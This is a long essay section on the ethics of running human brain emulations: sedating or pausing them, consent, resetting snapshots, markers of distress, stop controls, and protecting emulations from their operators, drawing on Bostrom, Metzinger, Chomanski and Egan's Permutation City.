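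### Whether it would still be an emulation

How suppressing distress affects an emulation's accuracy depends on the method. Under Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, an emulation's update rule F has to match the brain's own rule f. If the model includes receptors, adding a simulated drug changes the input I but leaves F the same. The result is still an accurate emulation of the person as they would be on that drug.

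Silencing a circuit changes F, because the neurons no longer respond to their inputs as the original's did. The model might resemble the original person after a brain injury. A virtual drug that acts only on a few chosen synapses also changes F, since no real drug could do that. The more precisely a virtual painkiller avoided side effects, the less its effect would resemble anything that could happen to the original brain.

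Suppressing distress directly makes an emulation less accurate, which matters most to researchers. An emulation with a silenced amygdala could mislead them about how a patient would respond to an antidepressant. The loss matters less to someone who hopes to live on as an emulation, because people remain themselves after taking a sedative, and often after a brain injury. For that person, a small loss of accuracy would be a good exchange for relief from terror.

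### Whether a calmed emulation can approve its own calming

If operators suppress an emulated person's fear and then ask whether the person wants the treatment to continue, a yes might not mean much, because the treatment could have removed the feelings that would have led the person to object. HumRRO's isolated staff found that even urgent personal matters came to seem unimportant, and someone in that state might agree to almost anything.

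Calming an emulated person does not automatically make their consent invalid. Doctors usually judge whether patients can make a decision by asking whether they understand the facts, see how the facts apply to them, can reason about the options and can express a choice. Many patients who take opioids every day can do all of this. Terror can also make consent unreliable, because a person who feels unable to breathe may accept any offer that would end that feeling. Some emulated people might be able to think about whether to consent only when calmed.

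In 2004 Leentjens and colleagues described a similar problem in a 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease. An electrical stimulator in his brain let him move about, but it also made him manic and unable to make decisions about his care. When his doctors switched it off, he could think clearly but was bedridden. They asked him to decide while it was off, and he chose to have it switched on again, even though this meant living in a psychiatric hospital.

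Operators could do the same by lifting the suppression before asking the person. The man with Parkinson's disease was uncomfortable but not terrified while he decided. An emulated person might be terrified, and even a few seconds of terror can cause lasting harm, as it has in patients who woke up paralysed during surgery. It would be safer to reduce the suppression gradually and repeat the question at several levels, stopping if the person became distressed. An answer that stayed the same at each level would be more trustworthy than one that appeared only under the strongest suppression. The operators could also check that the person could still refuse things, for example by offering a plainly bad bargain.

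None of this is possible if the emulation cannot communicate, so other people have to decide, guided by anything the person said before the scan. Those people should not profit from a calm and obedient emulation. Chomanski argues that emulations' vulnerability is more a matter of institutional design than of individual ethics. This decision is a good example, because an emulated person should not have to depend on having a kind operator who might make the right choice.

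### Calming at start-up and permanent suppression

A brief intervention at start-up is easier to justify. The emulated person is most likely to be confused in the first moments, when the operators also know least about whether their settings are right. A light simulated sedative could reduce the initial shock while the operators confirm the blood values and connect hearing. They could then lower the dose over several hours of subjective time. Because sedatives impair memory, the operators should repeat any explanation once the dose is low.

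The drug would need to be withdrawn carefully, because the brain adapts to it. When patients in the alprazolam research programme came off the drug after eight weeks, about a quarter temporarily had more panic attacks, or worse ones, than before treatment. A few hours of sedation should cause much less adaptation than eight weeks of treatment, but an emulation running at a thousand times normal speed would go through eight weeks in about 80 minutes. An emulation with fixed connections and fixed receptor sensitivity would be easier to treat in this respect. It would not adapt, so the drug would neither lose its effect nor cause a rebound.

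Permanent suppression would make most of these drawbacks worse. Emotional blunting that hardly matters for an hour could spoil a person's life if it never ended, and the person would more often face situations where they needed the fear they had lost. Permanent suppression might still be right for an emulation whose distress came from a scanning error that nobody could repair, as some people take medication for life. Even then, a treatment that the operators could adjust or withdraw would be better than deleting a circuit.

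Permanent suppression could also become a substitute for proper care. An operator who wanted only an emulation's reasoning might find it cheaper to remove its fear than to provide it with a body, a world and company. The emulated person would stop complaining and might sincerely say they were content. But they would still be isolated and deprived of sensory input, and the operator would find it easier to leave them that way.

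## Pausing, sedating, resetting or not starting the emulation

Operators who cannot yet provide a body and do not want to tamper with the emulated person's fear can still limit how long that person spends without input. The simplest way is to stop the emulation.

### Pausing and slowing down

To pause the emulation, the operators stop computing new states and keep the latest one in memory. No simulated neuron fires during the pause, so no brain activity could produce an experience. *Artificial Suffering* (Metzinger, 2021) says that people in a coma or under anaesthesia do not suffer, because suffering requires consciousness. A paused emulation is an even clearer case, since those people still have some brain activity.

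The person would notice no gap when the run resumed, unless something in their surroundings revealed it.

Slowing the emulation differs from pausing it because the computer still computes every state. If an emulation ran 65 times slower than a brain, a minute of terror would take 65 minutes by the clock but still feel like a minute to the person. Slowing gives the operators more time to notice a problem, but does not by itself reduce the person's distress.

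Someone paused in terror will still be in terror when the run resumes, so the operators have to fix the cause while the emulation is paused. A person paused for ten years would also lose ten years with their family, and a pause that nobody ever ended would be hard to tell apart from death.

### Converting a subjective limit into clock time

Suppose the operators decide how much subjective time anyone may spend without input. The speed factor is the number of seconds of simulated brain time that the computer gets through in one second of clock time, so:

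clock-time limit = subjective limit ÷ speed factor

For a limit of 15 subjective minutes (900 seconds) at 100 times real speed, the operators have 900 ÷ 100 = 9 seconds.

| Speed | Subjective time in one clock hour | Clock time for 15 subjective minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times real speed | About 42 days | 0.9 seconds |
| 100 times real speed | About 4 days | 9 seconds |
| Real speed | 1 hour | 15 minutes |
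| 65 times slower than real time | 55 seconds | 16 hours 15 minutes |

Nobody watching a screen could reliably stop a run within nine seconds, so at high speeds the limit would have to be automatic. At the slow speed, the emulation experiences only about 22 minutes per clock day, so a team could meet several times in that day to discuss what to do next.

Fifteen minutes is only an example, and probably too generous, given how quickly air hunger and paralysis can cause distress.

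The slow speed in the table comes from a real project included in Zanichelli and colleagues' survey. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, ran a network of 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,012 graphics chips. When the neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, each second of brain time took 65 seconds to compute.

This was not an emulation. The team scanned its senior author, Jianfeng Feng, with MRI, which cannot show individual synapses. They used the scans to estimate how likely each small brain region was to connect to each other region, and generated a network to match those estimates. The network averaged at most about 1,000 synapses per neuron, whereas a real neuron can have 10,000, and it left out learning and the delays in signals between neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues class such projects as feasibility studies. They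 also describe a simulation of the human cerebellum alone that ran 578 times slower than real time on an older supercomputer.

*Digital Twin Brain* (2023), a later paper on the same platform, reported that no existing technology could simulate nearly a whole human brain, with realistic structure, faster than real time. An emulation would need more detail than Lu's network, so unless hardware improves a great deal first, the earliest human emulations would probably run slowly, which would make them easier to supervise.

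Lu's results also suggest a flaw in limits based on clock time. When the neurons fired 30 times a second instead of 7, the slowdown rose from 65 to 118.8, and a day of clock time contained 12 subjective minutes instead of 22. The slowdown can therefore change during a run, depending on what the brain is doing. Counting simulation steps would be safer, because at a thousand steps per simulated second, 15 subjective minutes is 900,000 steps however long the computer takes to run them.

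### Keeping the emulation unconscious until its input is ready

Engineers can't learn much from a paused emulation. Before they let anyone wake up, they may need to check whether the program is stable, or whether signals from a simulated ear reach the right part of the brain. They could run these tests under a simulated general anaesthetic, since the parts of the cortex that first receive sound still respond under anaesthesia. The anaesthetic would be meant to prevent experience altogether, whereas the light sedation at start-up described earlier would only calm someone who was awake.

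An emulation would be easier to anaesthetise than a patient in some respects. The operators could set the drug's concentration before the first step of the simulation, so there would be no wait for the drug to take effect. They could also use a dose that would kill a patient, because a disconnected emulation has no heart or lungs to fail.

A modest dose of simulated anaesthetic would not be enough, because people can still have experiences after an anaesthetic has stopped them responding. A disconnected emulation can't respond even when fully awake, so operators could not judge the dose by its lack of response. The simulated drug might also not work if the emulation's receptors were modelled incorrectly, so the operators would need to be ready to pause the run as well.

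Sedation also only postpones the riskiest test, which is finding out whether the emulation can wake normally. That test should wait until the emulation's breathing signals, blood values and hearing are working.

The nearest precedent is an experiment on pigs' brains, reported in *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem* (Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues, 2019). The researchers built BrainEx, which pumps an oxygen-carrying fluid through a brain outside the body in pulses that imitate a heartbeat. The fluid has no blood cells and contains substances that protect cells from dying. According to ScienceAlert, they obtained 32 brains from a food-processing facility, so no animal died for the research. They connected the brains to BrainEx four hours after death and ran it for six hours.

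The treated brains kept more of their structure and lost fewer cells than untreated ones. Their blood vessels responded to stimuli again, and some synapses became active. Scientists had not thought a pig's brain could do any of this four hours after death, so the researchers had to consider whether it might also regain some awareness.

Medical Xpress (2019) reports that the researchers were ready to use anaesthetics and cooling to stop any organised electrical activity across the whole brain. Everyone had agreed beforehand that work involving such activity could not continue without clear ethical standards and institutional oversight. *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* adds that the team monitored the brains' overall electrical activity throughout. Vrselja told Medical News Today that they never saw the organised activity associated with perception or consciousness.

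This result is less reassuring because the fluid also contained lamotrigine, an epilepsy drug that dampens the firing of neurons. Without it, the brains might have been more active. *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury* later reported that when isolated brains were supplied with a blood-based fluid, adding a liver to the circuit helped preserve electrical activity in the cortex. So the BrainEx team's precautions were not excessive. The Transmitter reported in 2019 that the team planned longer runs to see whether consciousness could return, and would quickly suppress consciousness if it did.

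An emulation team could copy most of this: continuous monitoring, a prepared way to stop, and an agreement made before anyone was excited about the results. Pausing an emulation is also faster than cooling a brain or waiting for a drug to act, and does no damage. But the rule would be harder to follow, because an emulation team would be hoping for the organised activity that the BrainEx researchers hoped not to see. The team would have to decide in advance which signs of success should make them stop.

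### Going back to a snapshot

If an emulated person has already suffered, the operators can discard the current state and load a snapshot saved before the suffering began. This would work far better than any treatment for trauma in living people. The person's synapses would be exactly as they were before the episode, so the person would have no memory of it and no nightmares or flashbacks.

The operators would have to change something before restarting the emulation. With the same starting state and inputs, a model without random noise would go through exactly the same distress again. The operators would also need a snapshot from before the distress began, because one saved during a panic would restore the panic every time they loaded it.

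A reset erases the distress along with everything else that happened after the snapshot. Losing ten minutes is like the memory gap some sedatives cause, but losing a year would mean losing friendships, plans and perhaps a changed outlook. The person who had lived that year might regard a reset as being killed. The operators should ask the emulated person before any reset that would erase more than a brief test.

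### Whether erased suffering still counts

A post on the forum LessWrong, *an ethical puzzle about brain emulation*, approaches this through five cases:

- **A.** Someone scans John Smith's brain, tortures him, then restores his body and mind as though nothing had happened.
- **B.** A computer repeatedly runs a detailed simulation of his brain being tortured for ten seconds.
- **C.** The computer stores every state from that simulation, then loads them into memory one after another.
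- **D.** It does the same with encrypted states, and nobody has the key.
- **E.** It does the same again, but with a key as long as the data, so that the result is indistinguishable from random numbers.

The poster is sure that torturing Smith and then restoring him is wrong, and that writing random numbers into memory is harmless. But each case in the list seems to differ from the next only in a technical detail. Either the torture is acceptable, or at least one of those technical details makes a moral difference.

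Resetting an emulated brain after torturing it does not make the torture acceptable. Suppose a surgeon paralysed patients and gave them a drug that prevents memories, but no anaesthetic. Every patient would wake up satisfied, yet few people would knowingly choose that surgeon. A reset likewise removes the aftermath, which can be a large part of the harm. But if the emulation can feel, its terror was as bad as any other terror while it lasted.

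A difference in suffering is most plausible between running the simulation and replaying it. When the computer runs the simulation, it uses the update rule to work out each state from the previous one, whereas during a replay it loads the next state from storage and would load the same one whatever the previous state had been. Several commenters think the suffering happened when the computer first worked out the states, and that loading them again adds little or none.

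A serious objection is that if a replay lacks experience because it couldn't have gone differently, then experience depends partly on things that never happen. Suppose a programmer deleted all the code that a particular run never used. The run would be identical at every step, but the program could no longer respond to different inputs. It seems odd that deleting unused code could remove someone's pain. *Counterfactuals Can't Count*, a paper one commenter cites, uses an argument of this kind against the idea that computation is enough for consciousness. I know of no agreed answer, but an operator doesn't need one to treat a replay as much less worrying than a new run.

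Recording an emulation for later replay may take too much storage. The LessWrong post estimates that storing one byte for each of 120 trillion synapses, a thousand times a second, would take 120 petabytes for every second of brain time. Fifteen minutes would take 108,000 petabytes. Storing only the neurons' states would take over a thousand times less, but that is still a lot of data for a short test. Researchers could use far less storage by keeping one snapshot and a record of the inputs, then rerunning the model whenever they want to look at a particular moment. To find out why an emulation had panicked, they might therefore make it panic again, perhaps dozens of times.

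### Whether a repeated run adds more suffering

One could reply that an exact repeat adds nothing because it is the same experience. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) calls this view Unification, on which there is only one experience when two brains are in identical states. He defends the opposite view, Duplication, on which there are two.

Bostrom's main argument is that Unification has far-fetched ethical implications. If it were true, copying a brain in severe pain would create no additional pain, and torturing someone would cause none if an exact copy of their resulting brain state already existed elsewhere. He adds that the universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state probably occurs somewhere. Under Unification, nobody could then cause any pain, because all of it would already exist.

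The argument applies to repeats in time as well as copies in space. Bostrom points out that under Unification, someone's brain might stop producing experience at 10:34 tonight because it had begun to repeat a series of states that another brain went through millions of years ago. That is very hard to believe. The only published defence of Unification he could find was by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, who used it to argue that all conscious life is one person.

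Bostrom argues against Unification on the grounds that its consequences are unacceptable. This isn't a proof, but it is strong enough to act on. The dispute matters only for exact repeats. Most test runs would differ through random noise or changed settings, so they would be separate experiences under both views.

A thousand test runs of 15 minutes each would add up to 250 hours, or more than ten days, of sensory deprivation, even though the emulation would never remember more than 15 minutes of it. The total time therefore needs a limit, as well as the length of each run.

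Backup computers raise the same problem. Bostrom imagines splitting every wire and component of a computer lengthwise with insulation until there are two computers running the same mind. He concludes that the second experience begins when the insulation goes in, because each half could then carry on independently if it received different input. On this view, duplicating single components as spares does not create a second experience, since neither set could run the mind by itself. Running the same emulation in step on two complete machines, so that engineers can catch errors, would create one and double any suffering.

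### The case for not starting

In a 2021 paper, Metzinger calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He argues that evolution has already filled the world with suffering, and that conscious machines could do so again on a larger scale. Nobody has a good theory of consciousness, or a theory of suffering that applies to machines as well as animals. He thinks it is unethical to take such a large risk when nobody can calculate it. The ban could end before or after 2050, depending on what researchers learn.

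Metzinger also proposes four necessary conditions for suffering. The system must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, have states it wants to avoid, and be unable to experience its self-model as merely a model. A designer of new machines might leave one of these out, but an emulation's designer can't, because the aim is to copy a human brain, which meets all four. Pausing and deep anaesthesia prevent suffering by removing consciousness, which also leaves nobody to benefit from the emulation.

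Krzanowski (2024), in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, calls Metzinger's argument a category error. Krzanowski argues that we know people and some animals suffer, but conscious machines are imaginary, and Metzinger gives no good reason to think they would have the same properties. Krzanowski accepts Metzinger's paper as a general warning about uncontrolled AI, but does not think speculation can support a worldwide ban.

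This reply overstates Metzinger's position. Krzanowski says Metzinger claims that every conscious system will suffer, but Metzinger writes that self-conscious beings who do not suffer are easy to imagine. His argument requires only that some machines might suffer. The reply is also weakest when applied to a human emulation, because engineers would build it specifically to work as a human brain does. Anyone who thinks it could not suffer needs a reason, such as the theory that consciousness requires living neurons.

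Other problems with the ban are harder to answer. Metzinger does not specify which projects knowingly risk creating consciousness, and a complete wiring map of a mouse brain could be harmless anatomy or a step towards an emulated mouse that suffers. He assumes that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness, which many people would dispute. He also admits that the research needed to understand artificial suffering might be the first to produce it. Enforcement looks difficult too. Metzinger served on the European Commission's expert group on AI from 2018 to 2020, and says the group removed artificial suffering from its final documents mainly because industry lobbyists objected. He concludes that scientists will have to restrain themselves.

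Metzinger is no less worried now. In *Applied ethics* (2025), he cites an argument by Jeff Sebo and Robert Long that the chance of some AI systems being conscious by 2030 is much higher than one in a thousand, which is too high to ignore. But he now thinks the most immediate danger is that people will believe machines are conscious when they very probably are not.

Metzinger's proposed ban would end in 2050, probably before anyone had a human emulation to run, since Sandberg put even odds on one by 2064. The principle still matters for human emulation, but a condition would be more useful than a date. For example, nobody would start a human emulation until a simulated body had worked with emulated animals, and the blood values and breathing signals had passed their tests under deep anaesthesia.

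Waiting would delay any medical benefits, which is a real drawback, but it would do much less harm to the people waiting to be emulated. A preserved brain has no more experience than a paused emulation, so if the preservation lasts, someone who waits an extra thirty years will not experience the delay.

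## Detecting distress and letting the emulation stop the run

A time limit works even if nobody knows how the emulated person feels, but correcting a carbon dioxide level or pausing a run early depends on somebody noticing the person's distress. A patient can groan or pull away, but a disconnected emulation would be silent and still even if it were terrified. Discover Magazine reports that the legal scholar Hank Greely raised the same problem for brain tissue grown in laboratories, which has no body to express pain with.

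Operators can read every simulated neuron, which gives them one advantage over doctors. In *Do No Harm Policy for Minds in Other Substrates*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2019) argue that suffering should be easier to measure in a computer than in an animal for this reason. They prefer such measurements to self-reports, which a program could fake. But to detect fear from a complete record of neural firing, operators would still need to know which patterns indicate it.

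### Access, Monitor, Prevent

The philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley have proposed a procedure for getting from neural activity to feelings, which they call Access, Monitor, Prevent.

For the access step, designers must show before building a system that someone could in principle turn a normal human brain into it through small replacements. Each replacement may affect no more than a tenth of the brain and must not change how the brain's parts interact. Designers have to show this from theory, because building the intermediate systems would create the minds whose safety is in question.

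The test relies on David Chalmers' "dancing qualia" argument (qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red). In this thought experiment, a woman looks at a red apple while surgeons replace her neurons with chips that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did. If she would see green with an all-chip brain, and the surgeons could get there in about ten steps, then at least one step must change the colour considerably. The surgeons could install both versions of that part and switch between them. Her experience would jump from red to green and back, but she wouldn't notice, because both versions send the same signals to the rest of her brain. If asked, she would say she was still looking at a red apple.

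Saad and Bradley find it implausible that a rational person with a working brain could be so wrong about her own experience. They conclude that the chip brain's experiences must be similar to hers. The same reasoning applies to fear, since otherwise the switch could make terror come and go without her noticing.

Once a system has passed, its operators monitor it for the signs that accompany suffering in people, including reports, behaviour and brain activity. They then prevent it from entering those states, either by shielding it from the causes or by changing how it processes them. They may not simply delete a "pain centre", because the result would no longer match a normal human brain.

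Whole brain emulation suits this proposal unusually well, because an emulation is designed to copy human organisation. But the argument shows only that if an emulation has experiences, they are similar to a person's. Someone who accepts Block's biological theory could still say that an emulation has none.

The argument implies that a disconnected emulation feels what a human brain would feel with the same inputs, but no awake person has ever lost every input, so nobody knows what that would feel like. Shielding the emulation from stimuli would not help if the lack of stimuli is causing the distress. Monitoring for distress is also only as reliable as the markers it uses.

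### How good the neural markers are

The best-tested marker is for pain. In a 2013 study, Tor Wager and colleagues scanned people's brains while touching them with a hot probe, and found a pattern of activity across many brain regions that grows stronger with pain. In their first group, the pattern correctly identified at least 94% of the painful cases and mistook at most 6% of the cases of harmless warmth for pain.

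They also compared painful heat with the pain of rejection, which they produced by showing people photographs of a former partner. The pattern correctly classified 85% of the physical pain and 73% of the rejection. A detector like this would be poorly suited to a disconnected emulation. The emulation's pain nerves may well be inactive, and it is most likely to suffer from fear and loneliness, which a good pain detector should ignore.

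The marker also works better within one person than between people. In 2022 Xiaochun Han and colleagues combined eight studies with 295 participants. The marker closely tracked changes in a person's pain (effect size 1.45, which is very large), but was much worse at predicting which people felt more pain than others (0.49). In 2023 Prasad Shirvalkar and colleagues reported recordings from electrodes implanted in four people with severe chronic pain. They could predict each person's pain ratings from that person's own recordings. But the activity that accompanied chronic pain tended to differ from the response to a brief painful stimulus, so a marker for one could miss the other.

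The brain regions usually associated with pain can also be active without it. In 2016 Tim Salomons and colleagues pricked two people born unable to feel pain, and these regions responded much as they did in healthy volunteers.

Feng Zhou and colleagues published a brain-activity marker for fear in 2021. They developed it on 67 people who rated their fear while looking at frightening pictures, and tested it on two further groups of 20 and 31. Accurate prediction needed activity from many regions in and below the cortex, which is another reason not to rely on the amygdala alone. However, these volunteers knew they were safe in a scanner, so their fear may have little in common with that of someone who thinks everyone has forgotten them.

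Most of these markers come from functional MRI, which measures changes in blood flow, and an emulation may have no simulated blood flow. Operators would then have to use the simulated firing to calculate what a scanner would have recorded, which could introduce errors. A detector that is wrong 6% of the time would also raise 216 false alarms per subjective hour if it were checked once per subjective second.

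Operators could avoid some of this by recording the person's own markers before the scan. The person could hold their breath, watch a frightening film and lie in a dark room, rating how they felt each time. Operators would then not have to generalise from other people, though they would still have no markers for any state the living person had never been in.

Operators may be able to detect air hunger without a marker of feeling, by watching the brainstem neurons that command breathing. If the command to breathe keeps getting stronger and nothing relieves it, they should pause the run and check the carbon dioxide value.

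### What tests on unresponsive patients could add

Doctors face a similar problem with brain-injured patients who do not respond. For *Willful modulation of brain activity in disorders of consciousness* (2010), Martin Monti and colleagues scanned 54 patients with disorders of consciousness. They asked the patients to imagine playing tennis, which activates areas involved in movement, or walking around their home, which activates areas involved in navigation. Five patients could change their brain activity on request, according to HealthExec's *NEJM*. One of them then used the two kinds of imagery to answer yes or no. He got five out of six questions right, including one about whether he had a brother, according to Discover Magazine's *41 scans unlock hidden life in vegetative brains*. Monti told Medical News Today that doctors might use the method to ask patients whether they were in pain.

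An emulation's operators would want to ask the same thing, and could read the relevant brain areas without a scanner. But the emulated person has to hear the question, so an emulation whose auditory nerve carries no signal would fail the test even if it were fully conscious. A brain response to speech would not be enough to show consciousness. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* distinguishes patients who follow commands from those whose brains process language without evidence that they do so consciously.

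Failing such a test is weak evidence that someone is unaware. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, combined results from 353 adults at six centres. Of the 241 who did not visibly follow commands, 60 (25%) followed them on a brain scan or EEG. But the same kinds of test detected a response in only 43 (38%) of the 112 who did visibly follow commands. One likely reason is that the tasks require several minutes of concentration. The share of patients with hidden responses ranged from 2% to 45% between centres, which used different methods and recruited different patients.

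*Can she hear me?* (Hawkins, 2026) describes a patient who failed an imagery test and later said she had understood the task and tried to do it. Hawkins thinks doctors should presume that unresponsive patients are conscious whatever their scans show, and adds that they may suffer from fear or despair as well as pain. The same presumption should apply to a disconnected emulation, which may also suffer in these ways.

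Positive results can mislead too. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, applied ten published methods to EEGs from patients who had received no study command. Three of the methods found "responses" in 14% to 23% of the patients. When the researchers ran one of these methods seven times per patient, the share with at least one positive result rose from 14% to 63%. The exact rates are uncertain because the researchers had to reconstruct the methods, and a second reconstruction of two of them gave quite different figures. But an emulation team should test its decoder the same way, by running it on periods when nobody had asked the emulation anything and counting the answers it found.

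The perturbational complexity index is better suited to a disconnected emulation, because the person does not have to hear or do anything. Adenauer Casali, Marcello Massimini and colleagues introduced it in 2013. They send a magnetic pulse into the cortex and record the response with EEG. Then they convert the response into a grid of ones and zeros, with a row for each place in the cortex and a column for each moment, and measure how far a computer can compress it:

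index = c × log₂(L) ÷ (L × H)

c is the number of distinct patterns that the compression method finds, L is the number of cells in the grid, and H corrects for the proportion of ones. In deep sleep, the response is simple, so the grid compresses well. In someone awake, different areas respond in different ways, so the grid compresses badly and the index is higher.

In 2016 Silvia Casarotto and colleagues calibrated the index on 150 people. A cutoff of 0.31 separated all the conscious conditions from the unconscious ones. The conscious conditions included dreaming and ketamine anaesthesia, in which people have experiences but are largely cut off from the world. The index exceeded the cutoff in 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients and in 9 of 43 patients whom doctors had considered unconscious.

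To measure the index, operators could restore a snapshot, stimulate a patch of simulated cortex and stop the run a second later. They would also need to simulate the EEG, since the index's cutoff was worked out for scalp recordings. A high value would show that the model was active in the way a conscious brain is, but not that a computer can feel anything. It also could not distinguish contentment from terror. The index might be most useful for checking that a simulated anaesthetic was working.

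### A minimal channel and a way to stop

Asking the emulated person how they feel would be more reliable than most of these markers, and it would require only one sense and one movement. Operators could send speech through the auditory nerve and watch for the motor signal to look up, a movement many locked-in patients use to mean yes. They could then play a tone to confirm that they had received the answer. A scan of the brain alone would include the neurons that drive the eye muscles, because those neurons are in the brainstem.

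If the eye commands were unreliable, operators could use the method that helped the completely locked-in man in 2022. He spelled about one letter a minute by raising or lowering the firing of neurons near his electrodes to match a tone. Faster communication should be possible with practice. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues described a man with motor neurone disease who tried to speak while a computer read his brain activity through 256 electrodes and identified his words with 97.5% accuracy. An emulation's operators could read every neuron involved.

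The same channel could carry a stop signal, such as looking up three times. Like the time limits, the signal would have to take effect automatically, because at 1,000 times real speed an operator who took ten seconds to react would leave the person waiting nearly three hours.

In the novel *Permutation City*, Egan (1994) imagines how a stop control might fail. Paul Durham wakes as a "Copy", an emulation of himself in a simulated flat, and immediately regrets it. He opens a menu and selects the "bale-out" option. After a confirmation prompt, he receives a parachute pack, but the lever comes off when he pulls it. The pack contains only a note from the original Durham, who had paid someone to disable the control after the scan. International software standards required every Copy to have this control, but for technical reasons, not because Copies had rights.

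This novel illustrates several real weaknesses in a stop control, though fiction is not evidence about emulations. Durham's control is several menus deep and requires working eyes and hands, so a disconnected emulation could not use it. The operator can also remove it secretly. Using it ends one run but does not prevent another. After four earlier Copies baled out within 15 subjective minutes, the original Durham reran them hundreds of times with small changes to their surroundings, hoping to find one who would stay.

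A better control would pause the run, which the operators could reverse.

| What happens | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| The person gives the stop signal | Pause at once and notify someone outside the company |
| The person does not answer a regular check | Pause after a short subjective time |
| A distress marker rises, but the person says they are fine | Continue, check the input values and ask again soon |
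| The operators want to resume after a stop | Require a recorded change to whatever caused it |

The second row matters because a terrified, confused or heavily sedated person might not use the signal. Operators should describe the control calmly before the scan, given how volunteers reacted to an "Emergency Alarm" in the 1964 experiment.

Someone who can monitor every neuron may also be able to read the emulated person's private thoughts. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* proposes that emulations should have a right to conceal their mental states. Software could check the distress markers and show the operators only an alarm, at least once the emulated person can speak for themselves.

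### When the emulation asks to be stopped for good

A request for a permanent stop is harder to decide on than a request for a pause, because granting it may amount to helping someone die. BioEdge quotes Sandberg's view that if we may not pull the plug on a biological person, we may not pull it on their emulation. He foresaw that this could leave us with large numbers of emulation "patients" who need resources and have no realistic hope of a cure. Live Science reports his view that we would have a duty to care for emulations damaged by poor scans.

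Sandberg was discussing decisions that other people might make for an emulation. If his comparison also applies to the emulation's own decisions, it supports a right to stop the run. In many countries, a patient who understands the consequences can refuse a ventilator and die. An emulated person with the same understanding should presumably be able to refuse further computing.

A person's first request never to be woken again might be a response to something temporary, such as a wrong carbon dioxide value. Most locked-in patients who answered surveys did not want to die, though they had time to adapt first. The operators should therefore pause the run immediately and keep the snapshot while they correct whatever they can. They could then restart the person once, with hearing, comfortable breathing and someone to talk to, and ask again. Even one restart needs a strong justification, because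 the person asked never to wake again, and restarting them repeatedly until they give a different answer would be coercion.

The second conversation, about deletion, would need more than yes-or-no eye signals, though these are enough for a pause. Hawkins points out that patients who can only answer yes or no will rarely be able to discuss risks and alternatives well enough to give informed consent.

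If the person still wants to stop, keeping the snapshot forever leaves them at risk, because a thief or a later owner could run it. A person who never wants to wake again therefore has good reason to want every copy deleted. Deletion is irreversible, so someone independent of the operators should confirm the request first.

### Whether consent before the scan is binding

In Egan's novel, Durham had agreed five times to become a Copy, knowing the drawbacks. After waking as one, he realises he had prepared by thinking about the man who would remain outside the simulation. When a scan leaves the original alive, the person who consents may get most of the benefits while the emulation lives with the drawbacks.

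Before being emulated, someone might ask operators to ignore any request to stop during the first hour, because they expect to panic and then recover. Durham expected "Panic. Regret. Analysis. Acceptance." Some people with recurring mental illness sign similar directives, asking doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they object. This precedent offers some support for holding the emulation to the agreement, but psychiatric patients usually know from experience what an episode is like. A promise to endure emulation can't be informed, because nobody has experienced it.

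The Declaration of Helsinki lets volunteers in medical research withdraw at any time, whatever they agreed to beforehand. An emulation should have this right if it is the same person as the original, and it has an even stronger claim if it is a new person, because someone else gave the consent. Operators therefore don't have to settle whether personal identity survives the scan before letting the emulation withdraw.

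A person's wishes from before the scan matter more when the emulation cannot communicate. Hawkins describes how relatives decide for unresponsive patients based on the patient's stated wishes or, if there are none, on what they know of the patient's values. Before the scan, a person could say how long operators may run them without contact, how many restarts they would accept and who should decide for them. Operators should treat those limits as binding until the emulation can state its own.

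### Who should protect the emulation from its operators

None of these safeguards works if an operator can switch it off. Chomanski illustrates the problem with a thought experiment in which a genie offers a man called Balthasar the chance to give a frozen embryo a decent human life, on the condition that the child will always carry a device that lets Balthasar alter their mind or kill them. Accepting would be permissible if everyone reliably did what justice requires, but wrong in a world of sadists. Chomanski argues that in the real world the answer depends on what institutions make people like Balthasar do, and that the same is true of creating an emulation that depends on its operators for everything.

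Chomanski doubts that a central authority that licenses and inspects operators would work, because regulators are no more virtuous than the people they regulate and companies could capture the licensing body. He cites studies that found no effect of child protection investigations on children's welfare, and notes that there is little evidence that research ethics boards protect volunteers. Sandberg has suggested giving emulations legal ownership of their hardware, but Chomanski replies that the same imperfect people would have to enforce that right.

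He prefers to rely on competition to protect emulations. Emulated people who earned money could pay an agency to protect them and switch to another if it did badly. They might also choose between countries, which would compete for their taxes. Agencies would have a financial reason to look for mistreated emulations, because each would be a potential customer. If an emulation is the same person as the original, that person could sign a contract with an agency before the scan.

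This would work reasonably well for an emulation that has a job and can communicate. A disconnected one has no income and can't compare agencies or tell anyone that its agency has failed. Chomanski concedes that competition would probably not protect animal emulations, because they can't communicate their choices or sign contracts. A disconnected human emulation is in almost the same position. A contract signed before the scan would help, but the emulation could never complain, so a dishonest agency could collect its fee and do nothing.

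Chomanski suggests letting outsiders sue on behalf of emulated animals and keep part of the damages. That seems a better model for disconnected human emulations too, though he admits it would give some people a financial interest in finding abuse. The outsiders would also need evidence, and an operator who was mistreating an emulation would have no reason to hand over its records. Some authority would have to make operators keep logs and open them to inspectors. Competing inspectors could then do much of the checking, including regular tests of the stop control. In Egan's novel the control is compulsory, but nobody tests Durham's before he tries to use it.
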